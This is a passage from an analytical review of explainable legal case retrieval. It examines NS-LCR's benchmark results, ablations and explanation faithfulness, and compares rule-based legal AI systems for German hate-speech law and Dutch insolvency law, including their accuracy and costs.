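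### Ranking quality on LeCaRD and ELAM

LeCaRD contains 107 queries, each with 100 candidate criminal cases and four levels of relevance. Sun and colleagues also turned ELAM, the dataset of matched case pairs, into a retrieval task with 85 queries and 50 candidates each. They added NS-LCR to four neural rankers and compared it with three other ways of giving the same rankers information about the cited articles, such as appending the articles' text to the case. These are the NDCG values for the top ten results:

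| Neural ranker | LeCaRD: alone | Best alternative | NS-LCR | ELAM: alone | Best alternative | NS-LCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal-BERT | 0.728 | 0.746 | 0.758 | 0.641 | 0.657 | 0.688 |
| Lawformer | 0.739 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.701 |
| BERT-PLI | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.792 | 0.598 | 0.687 | 0.688 |
| BERT-ts-L1 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.613 | 0.631 | 0.687 |

NS-LCR improved every ranker, so here the explanation did not reduce ranking quality. It also beat the best alternative in seven of eight comparisons, though in one of them by only 0.001. The gains were largest when the neural ranker had little training data, which makes sense because the rules need no relevance labels.

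The larger gains on ELAM may be partly due to how the task was built. Most of the added candidates were cases that simple word matching did not rank in the top 100 for the query. Many probably involve other crimes, and a score based on the applicable article of law would easily rank those near the bottom.

The test sets also seem to have been small. Every published value on LeCaRD for the share of relevant cases in the top five is a multiple of 0.01, which is consistent with a test set of 20 queries. If there were 20 test queries, Criminal-BERT's rise from 0.43 to 0.44 amounts to one more relevant case in the top five across all queries. Sun and colleagues mark this rise as statistically significant, but a one-case difference could not be significant in a paired t-test over 20 queries, so the significance marks need checking unless they come from repeated runs.

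The ablation study adds the two modules separately. Each cell gives the NDCG on LeCaRD for the top ten and then for the top 30:

| Neural ranker | Alone | With law module | With case module | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal-BERT | 0.728 / 0.799 | 0.734 / 0.805 | 0.741 / 0.844 | 0.758 / 0.833 |
| Lawformer | 0.739 / 0.800 | 0.772 / 0.812 | 0.766 / 0.849 | 0.786 / 0.841 |
| BERT-PLI | 0.781 / 0.868 | 0.782 / 0.868 | 0.784 / 0.872 | 0.792 / 0.876 |
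| BERT-ts-L1 | 0.736 / 0.819 | 0.755 / 0.823 | 0.743 / 0.858 | 0.771 / 0.847 |

Using both modules together gave the best top-ten results for every ranker. But over the top 30, the case module alone did better than the two combined for three of the four rankers. Sun and colleagues also observe that the law module helps less further down the list.

These gains are weak evidence that the logic itself helps. The case module compares sentence vectors, whichever operator the display prints between the pairs. The law module uses real legal rules, but the study does not test whether averaging the predicate scores, or only checking whether the query and the candidate involve the same articles of law, would work as well.

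### Useful and convincing explanations

Sun and colleagues tested the explanations themselves in two ways. In the first test, a language model had to name the crime in the query. It received the facts and one relevant case, with or without an explanation. These are the accuracies for gpt-3.5-turbo:

| Dataset and prompt | No explanation | IOT-Match's explanation | NS-LCR's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
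| LeCaRD, no example | 0.675 | – | 0.769 |
| LeCaRD, with an example | 0.707 | – | 0.832 |
| ELAM, no example | 0.780 | 0.876 | 0.916 |
| ELAM, with an example | 0.794 | 0.888 | 0.969 |

An older model, text-davinci-003, also improved in every setting. This shows that the explanations are useful for the task, but they nearly contain the answer. An explanation that includes "steals a relatively large amount of private property" nearly identifies the crime as theft, and would do so even if the law-level score had no effect on the ranking. The explanations also left out predicates that scored below 0.5. For Article 264, the language model would have received only the first predicate, which gives a law-level result of 0.8 instead of 1, so the explanation did not fully account for the score.

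In the second test, three annotators rated explanations for 50 ELAM queries on a scale of 0 to 10 for how well they fitted the two cases and the law. The averages were 7.74 for IOT-Match, 8.75 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 8.95 for NS-LCR. GPT-4 gave similar ratings of 7.86, 8.71 and 8.86, but its prompt included the names of the systems it was rating.

The score for gpt-3.5-turbo shows why such ratings measure plausibility. The model had no part in the ranking and no access to what the ranker had used. It was given only the two cases and generated a reason why they might be relevant, yet its score was within 0.2 points of NS-LCR's.

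### Testing the rules for faithfulness

NS-LCR would be easier to test than most rankers because its formulas are known. A tester could take pairs of neighbouring cases from the final lists and compute how much each of the three rankings contributed to the higher-ranked case's lead, as with cases C and D above. If the law and case rankings together favour the lower-ranked case, the neural ranker decided the order and the displayed rules do not explain it. The share of such pairs would show how often the explanation misses what determined the order, but Sun and colleagues do not report it.

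A second test would set the highest-scoring predicate to zero, recompute the final ranking, and compare the change with that from zeroing a random predicate. This test edits a number inside the system, so it does not create the unfamiliar text that complicates deletion tests.

Testers also need to check whether each predicate's score tracks what its label describes. They could change the dashcam's value from RMB 2,587 to RMB 25 and see whether the score for "a relatively large amount" falls. Adding two earlier thefts should raise the score for "commits theft repeatedly". As controls, they could paraphrase the query or change an irrelevant number, such as the date. If the score for the amount stays at 0.8 when the dashcam is worth RMB 25, the displayed computation is still accurate, but the predicate's label is misleading.

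### Charges and legal elements as an intermediate step

Other retrieval systems use legal concepts without writing out statutes as rules. KELLER uses a language model to write a short summary of each crime in a case, then compares the summaries between cases, so a reader can see which crimes matched. The explanation is part of the computation, as in Select-and-Rank, but unlike a selected sentence, a generated summary can omit or misstate a fact.

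*GLIER* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) first generates the likely charges and legal elements for a query together, so that they stay consistent. It then ranks cases by combining its confidence in these with structural and lexical signals. Li, Lv and colleagues report better results than KELLER on LeCaRD and its successor LeCaRDv2, and robust performance with only 10% of the training data.

A lawyer can check a generated charge such as "theft" more easily than a sentence similarity. But GLIER merges several signals, so, as with NS-LCR, the explanation may not reflect what determined the ranking. A case could rank first because it shares words with the query, while the display shows a shared charge. GLIER ranks cases better than KELLER, but that isn't evidence that the displayed charge determines the ranking. A direct test would replace "theft" with "robbery" in the intermediate step, keep the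 query text unchanged, and measure how much the ranked list changes.

### Rules that compute the whole outcome

In some legal AI systems, a language model only answers questions about the facts, and fixed rules compute the outcome from its answers. This avoids the problem of merging signals. These systems decide cases instead of ranking them, but they show that when rules alone produce the result, citing those rules accurately explains how it follows from the answers.

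von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested one on section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred. An expert draws the offence as a tree. In a simplified version, a post is punishable only if it contains an attacking action, is suited to disturbing the public peace, and targets a protected group. An attacking action is either incitement to hatred or a call for violent or arbitrary measures. A language model answers each question at the ends of the tree with yes or no, using notes from legal commentaries, and ordinary "and" and "or" do the rest.

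One post in the dataset calls for wiping out "German potatoes", a slang term for ethnic Germans. Von Cossel finds an attacking action and a protected group, but no threat to the public peace, because Germans are the majority population. The tree shows that this last answer made the result "not punishable", and that changing it to "yes" would reverse the result. A predicate score of 0.8 in NS-LCR does not show whether that predicate determined the final rank or whether changing it would alter the rank.

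The comparison included a prompt that gave the language model the same elements, definitions and logical structure as text, and asked it to work through them. In that version, nothing forced the conclusion to agree with the steps. These are some of the results on 868 posts for which two lay annotators had agreed:

| Language model | Precision, rules | Recall, rules | Precision, prompt | Recall, prompt |
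|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that were punishable, and recall is the share of punishable posts that the system flagged. The rules greatly reduced false alarms for the first two models, but with GPT-5 mini the system missed 86% of the punishable posts. The same rules can therefore work well or badly depending on which model supplies the answers.

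Three things favour the rules in this comparison. A logical formula produced the reference labels by combining annotators' answers on 15 elements into a verdict, much as the tree does. The rule-based version also prompted the model with one narrow question at a time, which might help even without fixed logic. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, so an independent replication would be valuable. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, the best precision with rules was 0.62, though only nine of those posts were punishable.

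In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) applied the same design to Dutch insolvency law. Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act lets an insolvency practitioner undo certain transactions that harmed creditors, such as a director selling the company car to himself shortly before the bankruptcy. The rules are written in Catala, a programming language for legislation. Language models extract the dates and simple facts, then use earlier judgments to help decide whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors, and whether the parties knew or should have known that it would.

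With each of three language models, the system reached the same verdict as the court in six or seven of ten cases. These were mostly hard cases from a law journal. With so few cases, seven correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The system was weakest on knowledge of the harm, where its F1 score never exceeded 0.25.

In one of these cases, the transaction took place in 2005 and the bankruptcy followed in 2009. The law presumes knowledge for some transactions in the last year before a bankruptcy, and one model wrote that the presumption applied because the transaction fell within that year. The system applied its rules to the dates and correctly rejected the presumption, but the model's text still said that it applied. That text would have misled a user about the system's reasoning, which the list of inputs and rules showed accurately. In a system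 like this, the record of the rules is the explanation to trust, and any accompanying prose needs the same tests as other written reasoning.

The earlier judgments have a similar problem. Whether the models received zero, five or ten judgments made no clear difference to the scores, although it visibly changed the reasons they wrote. GPT-5.5 cited a 2006 decision to support its finding that a payment was voluntary, but it had reached the same finding without the decision. The citation is correct but probably not faithful by the causal standard that Wallat and colleagues proposed for citations. In another case, two models cited the same precedent for opposite conclusions.

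### What the rules cost

People have to write the rules, which takes time. A legal researcher spent about three hours building the tree for section 130(1) and another four to five refining it on about 50 posts. At that rate, the 441 articles in NS-LCR would take more than 3,000 hours, though NS-LCR needs only the logical form of each article, not the notes from commentaries. One set of rules serves every query under the same code, but amendments and new case law require updates, and an error in a rule affects every case to which it applies.

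The rules also rely on a neural network to decide whether open-textured terms apply. Legal scholars call a term open-textured if its application depends on context and judgment, like "relatively large amount" or "suited to disturbing the public peace". Rules can show that a result depended on such a term, but not why the network decided that it applied. In the German and Dutch systems, the language model answers the most contested questions. An explanation can therefore be completely faithful at the level of the rules without explaining the step that a lawyer would most want to challenge.

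Factual errors do more damage under strict logic than in NS-LCR. If an offence has three required elements and the model recognises each one correctly 90% of the time, independently, the system recognises only 73% of the true cases (0.9³). With five elements, it recognises 59%. In NS-LCR, a wrong predicate score may lower a good precedent's position, but the neural and sentence rankings can keep the case on the list. Those rankings can also override a correct predicate without appearing in the displayed rule, which makes the explanation less faithful. Missing a precedent is a serious problem in legal research, so a firm may reasonably prefer NS-LCR for searching, provided that the system shows all three rankings.

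Finally, all these rule systems depend on statutes that state the elements of a claim or offence. NS-LCR also needs judgments that name the articles the court applied, and a query whose crime falls under one of those articles. A Canadian lawyer could use such a system for theft, which the Criminal Code defines. The test for negligence comes largely from earlier judgments, so someone would first have to extract the predicates from them, and two lawyers might extract different ones.
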